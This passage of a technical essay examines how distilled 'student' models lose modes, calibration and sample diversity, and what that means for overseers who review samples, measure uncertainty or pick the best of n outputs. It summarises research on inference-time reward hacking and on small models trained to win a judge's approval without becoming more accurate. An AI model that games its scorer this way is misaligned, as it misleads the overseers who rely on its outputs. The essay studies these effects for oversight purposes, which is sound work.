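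With this change, the share of attempts in the preferred direction fell to 65% on average, and the block's final position was as accurate as before. Matching from the start of training made the policy less accurate, while starting it late left 77% of attempts in the preferred direction. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, the original policy always used the same arm and the repaired one used each arm half the time. But success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other. These robot results come from one training run per policy.

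These results make it harder to conclude that distillation caused a student to have only one mode. If the teacher always turns the block clockwise, a student that copies it perfectly does too. Researchers who compared the student with the demonstrations instead of with its teacher would blame distillation for losing modes that the teacher had already lost. Dong and colleagues' training loss can likewise preserve only the modes that appear among the teacher's 16 trajectories.

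### When one way of acting is enough

A robot can often complete a task with a single reliable mode. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, argue that a robot needs only some action that leads to success, whereas an image generator is also supposed to produce variety. They sampled actions from undistilled flow policies in situations chosen to be ambiguous and found single clusters instead of separate modes. Replacing the sampled action with the average of 64 samples reduced success only slightly, from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool Hang. If the policies had been choosing between very different movements, averaging should have reduced success much more.

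The same policy may be inadequate for an overseer who reviews several proposed movements and rejects unsafe ones. If a person is standing to the left of the post and all 16 proposals go left, the overseer can stop the robot but can't choose another route. A policy that has learned to react to people might change its plan by itself, so the danger is greatest when the obstruction is unlike anything in the demonstrations or when only the overseer knows about it. Failure detectors that look for disagreement among sampled actions would also have less variation to measure.

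An overseer who mainly wants predictable behaviour might prefer a single mode, since a robot that always passes on the left is easier to test and work beside. Someone who wants alternatives could train several policies separately, because Zhang and colleagues' policies settled on different directions in different runs. Distilling several students from one of those policies would probably not provide the same choice of directions.

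Alternative ways of acting also have to work. In a simulated task called Rotate QR Code, Zhang and colleagues' repair recovered a fourth one that the original policy never used, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts.

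## Whether a student's uncertainty still matches its errors

Even if a distilled robot policy keeps several routes past an obstacle, an overseer can't tell from that variety how often the robot will crash. Overseers who use the spread of a model's samples to measure its doubt need the spread to be wider when the model's errors are larger. Weather forecasting is the cleanest test of whether a student meets this requirement, because the actual weather arrives within days and researchers can compare the spread of the student's forecasts with the size of its errors.

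### Comparing spread with error

A forecaster runs a model many times from the same starting weather to get a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. If the ensemble is well calibrated, the real weather looks like one more member of it, so the ensemble's average should be about as far from the real weather as from a typical member. Jacq and colleagues, who distilled a weather model as well as image models, use this reasoning to justify the spread-skill ratio:

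spread-skill ratio = (typical distance of members from the ensemble average) / (typical error of the ensemble average)

They also apply a small correction for the number of members. A ratio below one means that the forecasts are overconfident.

Suppose an ensemble's members typically lie 1 degree from their average, and the average is typically wrong by 2 degrees, so the ratio of spread to error is 0.5. If the members' spread and the average's errors both follow a bell curve, the ensemble's 90% range extends 1.64 degrees either side of the average, but the truth falls outside it on about 41% of days instead of the expected 10%.

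A student that copies its teacher's spread exactly can still be overconfident if it is less accurate. If the teacher's spread and error are both 2 degrees, its spread-to-error ratio is 1. A student with the same spread but an error of 2.5 degrees has a ratio of 0.8, and its 90% range contains the true value 81% of the time. To be calibrated, the student would need a wider spread than its teacher.

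The ratio is also only an average. Suppose an ensemble always has a spread of 2 degrees, but its typical error is 1 degree on calm days and 2.65 on equally common stormy days. The typical error over all days is 2, so the ratio is a perfect one, although the spread gives no hint of which days are risky. Forecasters therefore also use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = (average distance from a member to the truth) − ½ × (average distance between two members)

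Lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be 10 degrees, two forecasts of 9 and 11 score 0, while two forecasts of 11 score 1. Accuracy improves the score, and disagreement improves it only when it helps the forecasts cover the true value.

### One-step students of GenCast

GenCast is a diffusion model from Google DeepMind that forecasts the global weather 12 hours ahead, then uses that forecast as the starting point for the next 12 hours. *Diffusion Distillation for Efficient Weather Ensembles*, by Yang, Briant and colleagues (2026), compares three ways of distilling it into a student that needs one network run per forecast step instead of 39: consistency distillation, distribution-matching distillation, and training with a loss based on the energy distance.

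The energy distance compares two models using only samples from them. Let S and S′ be two independent student forecasts, and T and T′ two independent teacher forecasts. The squared energy distance is

2 × (average distance from S to T) − (average distance from S to S′) − (average distance from T to T′)

It is zero if the two models have the same distribution and positive otherwise. The student can't affect the last term, so training can ignore it. Halving what remains gives the loss:

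loss = (average distance from S to T) − ½ × (average distance from S to S′)

This has the same form as the CRPS, with the teacher's forecasts in place of the real weather. Suppose the teacher forecasts 0 degrees half the time and 2 degrees the other half, depending on whether a cold front arrives.

| Student's forecasts | Average distance to teacher | Average distance between own forecasts | Loss |
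|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 in fifteen cases out of sixteen, otherwise 2 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 2 equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The first term alone can't distinguish these students. The second term rewards spread, but a student that spreads too far still scores worse because the first term then grows faster. The loss also penalizes wrong proportions, whereas the Chamfer distance that Dong and colleagues used for robots is zero even for a student that covers both options in a ratio of fifteen to one. Training draws samples from the teacher, so an outcome that the student never forecasts still contributes to the loss. It would contribute nothing to reverse KL, which is averaged over the student's own samples.

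Yang and colleagues drew 24 forecasts from each model for every training example. They added a second loss, the distance between the student's average forecast and the weather that followed. They used only the average because pulling all 24 forecasts towards one observed outcome could have reduced their spread.

The tests used 25-member ensembles over ten days, from 12 start dates in the second half of 2022. The consistency and distribution-matching students had good average forecasts for the first few days, but their spread-skill ratios showed overconfidence and their CRPS worsened faster than the teacher's. The distribution-matching student was overconfident even though its training included a regression on teacher samples, which Yin and colleagues used to recover a missing mode in a toy example. The energy-distance student had the lowest errors of the three and stayed close to the teacher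 in both CRPS and spread, though it fell behind the teacher on some variables at longer range.

Only the energy-distance student learned from the observed weather, so the energy distance may not explain all of the improvement. Lowering the error of the average forecast raises the spread-skill ratio even if the spread stays the same. The evaluation also used only twelve start dates, and its test of extreme weather covered a single storm, Typhoon Nanmadol. The student placed that storm's centre more accurately than the teacher did over most of the forecast.

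The student was about five times faster than the teacher, a smaller gain than the cut in network runs. One 12-hour step for 20 members took the teacher 112 seconds and the student 21. If every run of the network takes the same time, the student spent about 19 of its 21 seconds on something other than running the network.

### Training against the weather itself

Jacq and colleagues distilled GenCast into a student that takes eight steps. They report a 7.5-fold speed-up, but they count 59 network runs for the teacher, not 39, so the savings in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

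The first stage is moment matching, which is related to distribution matching. The student predicts the clean weather map from a noisy one, and the method adds some noise back to the prediction. The teacher then estimates the average clean map from this new noisy map. A second network, trained on the student's predictions, does the same for the student. Training reduces the difference between the two estimates. If the averages agree at every noise level, the student's and teacher's distributions are the same.

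In the second stage, they continued this training and added a reward for a low CRPS, measured against the real weather 12 hours later. The table compares the students with the teacher over many combinations of weather variable and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). Churn is extra noise that GenCast normally adds during sampling.

| Model | Average improvement in CRPS | Share of combinations better than teacher |
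|---|---|---|
| Teacher without churn | −0.57% | 14.2% |
| Moment matching, original settings | −1.32% | 4.9% |
| Moment matching, tuned settings | 0.82% | 75.0% |
| CRPS reward, trained on past weather | 1.11% | 89.2% |
| CRPS reward, trained on own forecasts | 1.51% | 93.0% |

Moment matching alone left the student overconfident, even though its settings were tuned and its CRPS was better than the teacher's. Adding the reward corrected most of this overconfidence, and the student's spread-skill ratio then generally matched or improved on the teacher's, except for humidity. The version with the best CRPS had a slightly worse spread than the version trained on past weather, so a better CRPS doesn't guarantee a better spread.

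Training rewarded only 12-hour forecasts, but the student's advantage over the teacher grew at longer lead times, up to a week. This is good evidence that the student really improved, rather than merely learning to do well on the rewarded measure. It isn't evidence that distillation improves calibration, because the reward came from comparing the student's forecasts with real weather, and a developer could presumably improve the teacher with the same reward.

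### Why consistency students fail here but not on images

Consistency-type students largely kept their coverage in the comparison of image models but failed on weather. One possible explanation is that the image students took four steps and the weather student took one. Mapping similar noise to very different outputs is hardest in a single step.

The student may also have copied an overconfident version of its teacher. GenCast's forecasts rely on churn, which is random noise added during sampling, but Yang and colleagues trained the consistency student on the teacher's deterministic paths, which have no churn. When Jacq and colleagues switched off churn in GenCast itself, its forecasts became overconfident. Prasad and colleagues suspected the same cause when their robot student favoured one side of a block. Neither weather study tests this explanation for the student.

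A coverage test can also miss a loss of spread that a calibration test would detect. Suppose distillation shrinks a student's spread to 70% of the teacher's without changing its average. An outcome at least one standard deviation above the teacher's average then appears in about 8% of samples instead of 16%. With 64 samples, both models almost certainly produce it, so a coverage test would find no loss. But if the teacher was calibrated, the student's spread-skill ratio is 0.7 and its 90% range contains the true value only 75% of the time. A consistency student of an image model could have lost this much spread without its coverage scores changing noticeably.

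Unlike an image generator, GenCast feeds each output back in to produce the next, taking 20 steps to make a ten-day forecast. If each step has slightly too little spread, the shortage could add up.

### Adjusting the spread afterwards

A developer may be able to correct an overconfident student without retraining it. Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Long-Range Distillation* with guidance, the setting that image generators use to follow a prompt more closely. Their teacher, DLESyM, moves forward six hours at a time. They used it to simulate about 15,000 years of weather, then trained diffusion models on this record to forecast one, four or twelve weeks ahead in a single jump. The student therefore takes fewer steps through time but still needs 18 denoising steps per forecast.

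Here the "prompt" is the recent weather. With guidance weight w, the student aims to sample from a distribution proportional to

(probability given recent weather)^w × (probability in general)^(1−w)

At a guidance weight of w = 0, the student doesn't use recent weather and draws from the usual range for the time of year. At w = 1, there is no guidance. Suppose temperatures normally vary by 5 degrees around their seasonal average, and recent weather narrows the forecast to 2 degrees. If both distributions are bell curves, a weight of 0.5 gives a spread of 2.6 degrees and a weight of 2 gives 1.5 degrees.

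Martin and colleagues measured the effect on one-week forecasts of air pressure patterns, with 32 members and over 400 start dates. The spread fell steadily as the guidance weight rose, and the spread-skill ratio was close to one at a weight of one. Above that, the forecasts became narrower and less accurate. This may be because guidance changes more than the spread. Under the formula, a weight of 2 in the example also moves the average forecast about 9% further from the seasonal average than the evidence supports.

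In this test the student was better calibrated than its teacher. The teacher, DLESyM, always gives the same forecast for the same starting weather, so Martin and colleagues had to disturb the starting conditions to get an ensemble. That ensemble was overconfident at every strength of disturbance they tried. The student had learned from thousands of simulated years how widely outcomes vary after similar weather. But the forecasts were compared with another DLESyM simulation, so the result shows calibration to the teacher's simulated weather rather than to real weather.

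Any such adjustment needs a record of past errors to determine its size. It also changes the spread by roughly the same rule everywhere, so it can correct the average ratio of spread to error without restoring the student's ability to distinguish days when large errors are likely from days when they are not.

### Variation within a student and between students

Language models rarely get the steady supply of verified outcomes that forecasters have, so researchers more often compare a student's uncertainty with its teacher's. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) separates variation within a student (how much its answers to the same question differ) from variation between students (how much separately trained students disagree).

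Distillation can turn the first kind into the second. In the earlier example, the teacher answered A 70% of the time and B 30%, and a student that memorised one stored answer always repeated it. If the developer samples a new answer for each student, about seven students in ten always answer A and the rest always answer B. As a group, the students are as uncertain as the teacher, but an overseer normally has only one of them.

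Cui and Pei tested this on biomedical questions, with GPT-2 as the teacher. They trained ten copies of a smaller model, DistilGPT2, on one sampled teacher answer per question. When they drew 1,000 answers from each model, the students' answers covered a narrower range than the teacher's. In a separate experiment, even small changes to the students' starting weights made the trained students disagree more with one another and match the teacher less well.

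Cui and Pei also prove that students are narrower than their teacher on average, provided that the pooled answers of all possible students are no more varied than the teacher's. The proof uses the fact that a pool of distributions has at least as much entropy as its members have on average. If half the students always answer A and half always answer B, each has zero entropy, but the pool has 0.69 nats. The condition is needed because a student too weak to match its teacher can be broader than it. Using variation in meaning as a stand-in for entropy, Cui and Pei found that the condition held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

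The narrowing didn't occur when 20 students started from identical weights and learned from identical teacher answers. They varied more than the teacher, though the difference was negligible.

An overseer needs to know which questions a student's answers vary on, as well as how much they vary. For each question, Cui and Pei measured how much the teacher's ten answers differed in meaning from one another, and did the same for the student's. They then fitted a straight line predicting one model's variation from the other's and calculated R², the share of the differences between questions that the line explains. The table also shows how similar the student's answers are to the reference answers.

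| Training | Teacher answers per question | R² | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On reference answers, without a teacher | 0 | 0.151 | |
| One teacher answer | 1 | 0.071 | 0.319 |
| Several teacher answers | 5 | 0.138 | 0.353 |
| Averaging | 5 | 0.144 | 0.365 |
| Variance weighting | 5 | 0.152 | 0.365 |

With one stored answer, the student's variation was almost unrelated to the teacher's. Storing more answers helped, but even the best method only restored R² to the level of a student that had never learned from the teacher. An overseer who used such a student's disagreement to guess where the teacher was unsure would guess poorly.

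Cui and Pei take two remedies from statistics. Averaging k teacher responses divides the noise variance in a numerical target by k. Variance weighting combines the teacher's estimate with the student's own, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the teacher's variance is 4 and the student's is 1, the teacher gets a weight of 0.2 and the student 0.8. These weights give the least noisy combination when both estimates are unbiased. But a student that has become narrow for the wrong reasons also has a low variance, so the formula would give it too much weight. The remedies reduced disagreement between students in the experiments with regression and small neural networks. Variation between the language model students did not fall, measuring 0.015 with one answer and 0.017 with five.

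### Classifiers that are less sure and no less accurate

Uncertainty is easier to compare with errors in classifiers, because every test example has a correct label. Cui and Pei trained some students only on the label that the teacher considered most likely. On Covertype, a task of identifying forest types from map data, a simple student matched its teacher's accuracy of 72%. However, the student's average entropy was 0.41, compared with the teacher's 0.80.

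This drop is real, although they treat it as insignificant because the two averages, plus or minus one standard deviation, overlap. Those standard deviations describe how much entropy varies from one example to the next. With 10,000 test examples, the averages themselves are accurate to within about 0.003. For both the teacher and the student, entropy was 0.11 higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The student had become too confident overall, which a developer can correct by rescaling its confidence, but it still tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

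A student trained to match its teacher's full probability distribution can still be less well calibrated than the teacher. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, shows this by plotting confidence against accuracy for a large teacher and a small student trained this way. Suppose the teacher is 90% confident on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right. If the student is also 90% confident on each question but gets only 75 right, it has inherited the teacher's confidence without its accuracy.

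The teacher can also be the source of the problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, argue that ordinary training makes teachers too confident to pass on useful uncertainty. They first retrain the teacher with a reward for entropy on examples it gets wrong or finds hard. Then, if the teacher's top choice is still wrong, they move some of its probability to the correct label before the student sees it. The amount is the smaller of

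0.5 × (probability of the wrong choice) and 0.7 × (probability of the wrong choice − probability of the correct label)

If the teacher gives the wrong label 80% and the correct one 15%, the method moves 40 points from the wrong label to the correct one, so the student learns from 40% for the wrong label and 55% for the correct one. The other labels keep their probabilities.

The students were small versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification. On Banking77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 types, the new student's average confidence in its wrong answers was about 28%, compared with 75% to 86% for students trained with three other methods. A student that was unsure of everything would also have low confidence in its wrong answers, so a better sign is that the new student's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared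 with 0.83 for ordinary distillation. The smaller of two student sizes also became more accurate, at 91% compared with 81%.

The benefit was much smaller on tasks with few possible labels. On AG News, which has four topics, the student was about 80% confident when wrong, no better than the best alternative. Kim and colleagues tested only tasks with one correct label, and both of their steps need that label during training. Like the CRPS reward for weather, their method uses information about where the model was wrong to train it. The retrained teacher was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, yet its students did better, so the most accurate teacher isn't necessarily the best for calibration.

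### Measuring the student's own errors

An overseer can check the student on examples with known answers instead of relying on inherited confidence. Huang describes a standard method, conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible labels. For example, to get sets that contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, the overseer can score 99 held-out examples, each by −ln of the probability the student assigns to the correct label. The 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the set includes every label with a score no higher than the threshold.

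The guarantee holds for any model, including a badly calibrated student, as long as the new inputs resemble the held-out ones. A poor student produces larger sets, and a set that includes nearly every label is useless. The guarantee is an average over inputs. If 82% of inputs are easy and their sets contain the truth 99% of the time, the sets for the remaining hard inputs can miss it half the time and the average still reaches 90%.

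Huang proposes distilling calibration from the large model to make the small model's sets more informative, and passing inputs to the large model when the small one can't be relied on to agree with it. Passing inputs on loses some of the student's speed, but only for a fraction of them. The evidential students of Nemani and colleagues learned to predict their teacher's disagreement in a single pass. They would need the same kind of check, because they too learned about the teacher's uncertainty rather than their own mistakes.

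### Agents that act over many steps

Calibration is harder to define for agents, meaning language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searches and tool calls. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated about the whole task. Suppose an agent is 95% confident at each of ten steps and is right 95% of the time at each. It gets all ten right about 60% of the time if its errors are independent, but 95% of the time if they always occur together, even though its confidence at each step is equally accurate in both cases.

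Distillation could therefore damage an agent's calibration in a way that step-by-step comparisons with the teacher would miss. A student might be wrong as often as its teacher at each step but spread its errors over more tasks, so fewer tasks would succeed.

In experiments on four models, with tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Some agents also became overconfident late in a task, but averaging over all steps hid this. The experiments didn't compare teachers with students, and whether a student agent keeps its teacher's calibration appears to be largely untested. A useful test would compare each model's stated confidence at several points in the same tasks with whether its own attempt eventually succeeded.

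## What is lost when the best of several samples is chosen

An overseer who picks the best of several samples doesn't need a calibrated model, but can replace a bad output only if a better one is among the candidates. If a student's outputs vary so little that all the samples share the same fault, the overseer must either accept the fault or reject every sample. However, a student takes less compute to run than its teacher, so the overseer can draw more samples from it with the same compute.

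### Equal cost instead of equal numbers

In the earlier ten-prompt example, the teacher succeeded 30% of the time on every prompt, while the student succeeded 90% of the time on five prompts and never on the other five. If the teacher takes 50 steps per picture, the student takes 4, and every step uses the same compute, two teacher pictures use as much compute as 25 student pictures. The table shows the expected share of prompts with at least one success, including for a second student that succeeds 1% of the time on the five prompts the first student always fails.

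| Steps per prompt | Teacher samples | Student samples | Teacher | Student, 0% on hard prompts | Student, 1% on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 150 | 3 | 37 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 4 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 10 | 125 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Drawing more samples can make up for a low chance of success, but not for a zero chance. The student with a 1% chance on the hard prompts falls behind the teacher once the budget exceeds about three teacher samples. With a 2.8% chance, it would never fall behind, because 12.5 of its samples would be as likely to include a success as one teacher sample. When successes are rare, a student that costs a twelfth as much per sample can match the teacher on the same budget if each sample is about a twelfth as likely to succeed.

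### The cost of scoring

A person or program must also score each sample, which takes about the same amount of work whichever model produced it. If scoring one sample takes as much work as s steps, the overseer can generate and score (50 + s) / (4 + s) student samples for the same work as one teacher sample. The last column of the next table shows how often the student must succeed on a prompt to match a teacher that succeeds 30% of the time.

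| Scoring cost, in steps | Student samples per teacher sample | Success rate the student needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 5.1% |
| 50 | 1.9 | 17.5% |
| 500 | 1.1 | 27.9% |

When the scorer is slow, such as a person who studies each picture, the student's speed hardly matters. If the reviewer has time for 16 pictures per prompt, the teacher reaches 0.997, while the student reaches 0.57 even with a 1% chance on the hard prompts. *NOVA* (2026), an analysis of AI systems that search for new knowledge, likewise concludes that checking limits the rate of discovery when it takes far more resources than generating.

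An automatic scorer that takes little compute could pick a shortlist for the reviewer. This would make the student's extra samples useful again, but only if the scorer ranks good outputs near the top. *NOVA* points out that no general formula can divide a budget between generating and checking without a measure of how good that ranking is.

Automatic scoring can also take a lot of computation. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested language models that write out their reasoning as they check a solution, and found that good results usually took at least 32 verifications. A stronger verifier matched a weaker one with up to 16 times less computation. For coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) calculates that choosing among n finished attempts requires n full attempts plus the scoring. Comparing candidate actions at selected steps can take less computation, because the candidates share the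 work done up to that point.

Scoring the candidates sometimes isn't worth the compute. In tests on questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that a verifier didn't help, and sometimes made results worse, when a simple vote already did about as well as any choice among the candidates could. This may often happen with a narrow student, because choosing among sixteen nearly identical answers makes little difference. If the verifier is more accurate when it answers the question itself, asking it directly gives better results and uses less compute.

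### Tests at equal cost

No published test appears to compare few-step image students with their teachers at equal compute. Wang and colleagues compared equal numbers of pictures, but their results imply some equal-compute ones. Their ADD student was ahead of its 50-step teacher with up to 16 pictures each. The expected best score can't fall as the number of pictures grows, so the student would also be ahead with 200 pictures to the teacher's 16, which take the same compute. The most strongly guided DMD2 student fell behind once each model made eight or more pictures, but it should at least match the teacher when given the compute the teacher needs for four. The lost coverage therefore matters most to people with large budgets or expensive scorers.

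A test that gave the teacher and student equal compute would need a very reliable grader, because the student would generate more samples and so have more chances to pass by mistake. At its measured error rate, GenEval2's grader would wrongly pass at least one of 64 bad pictures 2% of the time, but at least one of 800 bad pictures 22% of the time.

In *Thinking Slow, Fast*, Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared language model teachers and students at equal generation time. They distilled Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into students based on Mamba, an architecture that generates long texts and large batches faster. The students were up to 4.2 times as fast as their teachers. On 500 problems from MATH, the students solved slightly fewer with the same number of attempts but reached the same coverage in nearly half the time.

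The students' advantage shrank when the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a reward model (a model that scores answers), and at large time budgets teachers were more accurate than students of the same size. One likely reason is that majority voting selects a model's most common answer, so more samples stop helping if that answer is wrong. The comparison also left out scoring time, even though the reward model, at 8 billion parameters, was larger than any model it scored.

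Comparisons of small and large models that aren't teacher and student show a similar pattern. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) found that a smaller model can have higher coverage and diversity at a fixed sampling budget. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model always covered more of MATH than a 70-billion-parameter one for the same computation, but the larger model almost always did better on competitive programming. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that small models are the better choice at first and then level off. The rule about zeros predicts this leveling off if the small model almost never solves the remaining problems.

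### When the scorer makes mistakes

A scorer that sometimes accepts wrong outputs weakens the case for cheap samples. Suppose each sample is right with probability a, and wrong but accepted with probability f. If the scorer accepts every right output and the overseer resamples until something passes, the result is right with probability

a / (a + f)

If 1% of samples are wrong but the scorer accepts them, a teacher that succeeds on a prompt 30% of the time is right in 97% of its accepted outputs. A student that succeeds 1% of the time is right in only half of its accepted outputs, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that share. Extra samples can make up for a low success rate only if false acceptances are much rarer than correct outputs.

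Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limit matters in practice. On two coding benchmarks with incomplete tests, programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. When wrong programs were penalised, the best number of attempts was often below ten. But smaller models aren't always worse. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model had fewer false positives than a general 70-billion-parameter model.

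Best-of-n can be more harmful than accepting the first output that passes, because it selects the output with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible outputs, two of which are rare and badly overrated.

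| Output | Probability | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

We can treat Wahi's model as the teacher and compare it with two narrower students, one that never produces D or E and one that never produces C. The next table gives the average true quality of the selected output, assuming each student produces the remaining outputs in their original proportions.

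| Samples | Teacher | Student without D and E | Student without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The teacher does best with eight samples. Beyond that, selection picks D and E increasingly often. The student that lost those two outputs is safer because it no longer produces anything the scorer overrates. The student that lost C does worse than the teacher at every sample count. Narrowing does not protect against a scorer that overrates a common output. With Wahi's second scorer, which gives A a score of 0.90, taking even a second sample lowers the average quality.

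The student can lose its safety advantage when it gets the same compute as the teacher, because it draws more samples and so has more chances to produce a bad output. If a teacher produces an overrated output 1% of the time, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including at least one. If a student produces one only 0.1% of the time, the 200 samples it can draw with the same compute have an 18% chance. An overseer who wants the benefit of a narrower student also has to limit the number of samples.

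*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the shortfall from the best achievable quality grows at least in proportion to the scorer's error times the square root of n. In that case, the harmful output has a probability of at least 3/n, so n samples include it about 95% of the time.

Whether quality peaks at a practical number of samples, n, depends on the scorer. As n grows, quality can keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues argue that quality changes direction at most once, but it can do so more often if good and bad outputs alternate as scores increase. Overseers should measure true quality at several values of n for each model, because the best n for the teacher may not be the best for the student.

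Some recent experiments found no peak in the gain from adding candidates. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), language models acting as judges chose among answers to open-ended questions. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40. A separate, larger model graded the chosen answers, but any mistake it shared with the judges would have gone unnoticed.

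Other judges choose poorly even from a few candidates. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given, partly because it gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two candidates, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this share from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison was right 94% of the time when the candidates differed greatly in quality, but only 66% when they were close. A judge may therefore choose badly among a narrow student's similar outputs, though a wrong choice there also loses less quality.

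Different judges can also miss the same errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small language models to answer school mathematics problems in ways a judge would accept. The judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Requiring three judges from different model families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. Zhou saw the same pattern with best-of-n selection and no training. The remedy makes scoring an answer take about as much compute as solving the problem, so it also removes much of the benefit of a student that takes little compute to run.

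### How far selection can move a model

Best-of-n returns only outputs that the model samples, which limits how much it can change the model's behaviour. Rank all the model's possible outputs by score, and let u be the share that score below a given output. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, the density of u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The reverse KL between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected outputs, which comes to

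ln n − (n − 1)/n

The usual formula for the KL divergence between the best of n samples and the model's ordinary output is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 4.55 for 256. Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model rarely produces the same output twice. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however many samples the overseer draws. In general, the divergence levels off at −ln p as the number of samples grows, where p is the probability of the top-scoring output.

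Selection therefore changes a narrow student less, which limits both the benefit and the harm. Wahi shows that if the scorer's errors span a range of width M, selection can add at most M × √(KL/2) to the average overestimate. For a student that already produces the top-scoring output 90% of the time, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.11, so the added error is at most 0.23M for any number of samples. For a model that never repeats itself, the limit is already 0.96M at 16 samples, close to the largest possible increase of M. The formula covers only the error that selection adds, not the error the overseer starts with if the scorer overrates the student's usual output.

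### Students that imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n is slow because the model has to write n outputs to deliver one. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained language models to produce in a single sample what best-of-n would have selected. The teacher in this case is the original model combined with its scorer. The student can be the same size as the original model, since the saving comes from drawing one sample instead of n. When each output is individually improbable, the student's target probability for an output y is approximately

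n × (original probability of y) × (share of the original model's outputs that score below y)ⁿ⁻¹

Sessa and colleagues estimated that share by sampling and trained the student on an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL. In a summarisation task with n = 8, the mixture brought the student close to the target by both measures. It raised scores about as much as reverse KL alone and more than forward KL alone. Google DeepMind used a version of the method for its Gemma 1.1 models.

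The approach suits systems that have no time to generate several candidates. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) applies it to live voice conversations, where the speaker would otherwise wait for several complete replies before hearing the best one. It was less effective in robot learning, where *FASTER* (2026) found that training a policy to imitate the best-of-n action did substantially worse than choosing among samples of starting noise. *FASTER* attributes this to the scorer changing during training, which kept changing the policy's target.

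A second round of selection improves the average less than the first. Suppose a student imitates best-of-4 perfectly. On the scale of u, the original model's samples average 0.50 and the student's average 0.80. The best of four student samples is equivalent to the best of 16 original samples, which averages 0.94. The first round of selection raises the average by 0.30, the second by 0.14, and a third would raise it by 0.04. Sessa and colleagues use the same equivalence in training by having the student repeatedly imitate best-of-2 of a recent version of itself. Its scores kept rising, whereas they levelled off when the student imitated best-of-n of the original model only.

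Selecting again with the same scorer can also lower quality. In the five-output example, a student that perfectly imitates best-of-16 selection has an average quality of 0.63. If an overseer then picks the highest-scoring of 16 student samples, this is equivalent to picking the highest-scoring of 256 original samples, and average quality falls to 0.18. Overseers therefore need to know whether a developer has already trained the model to imitate selection, and with which scorer.

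Switching to a different scorer helps only if the student still produces answers that scorer would rank highly. Suppose 30% of the original model's answers are cautious, and the developer's scorer ranks all of them below the rest. A student trained on the best of eight samples gives a cautious answer only when all eight would have been cautious, which is 0.0066% of the time. A reviewer who prefers caution would have a 99.7% chance of finding a cautious answer among 16 samples from the original model, but a 0.1% chance among 16 from the student. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound that reflects this loss, showing that the forward KL from the original model to best-of-n is at most n − 1 − ln n. For n = 8, this is 4.9 nats, compared with 1.2 for the reverse KL.

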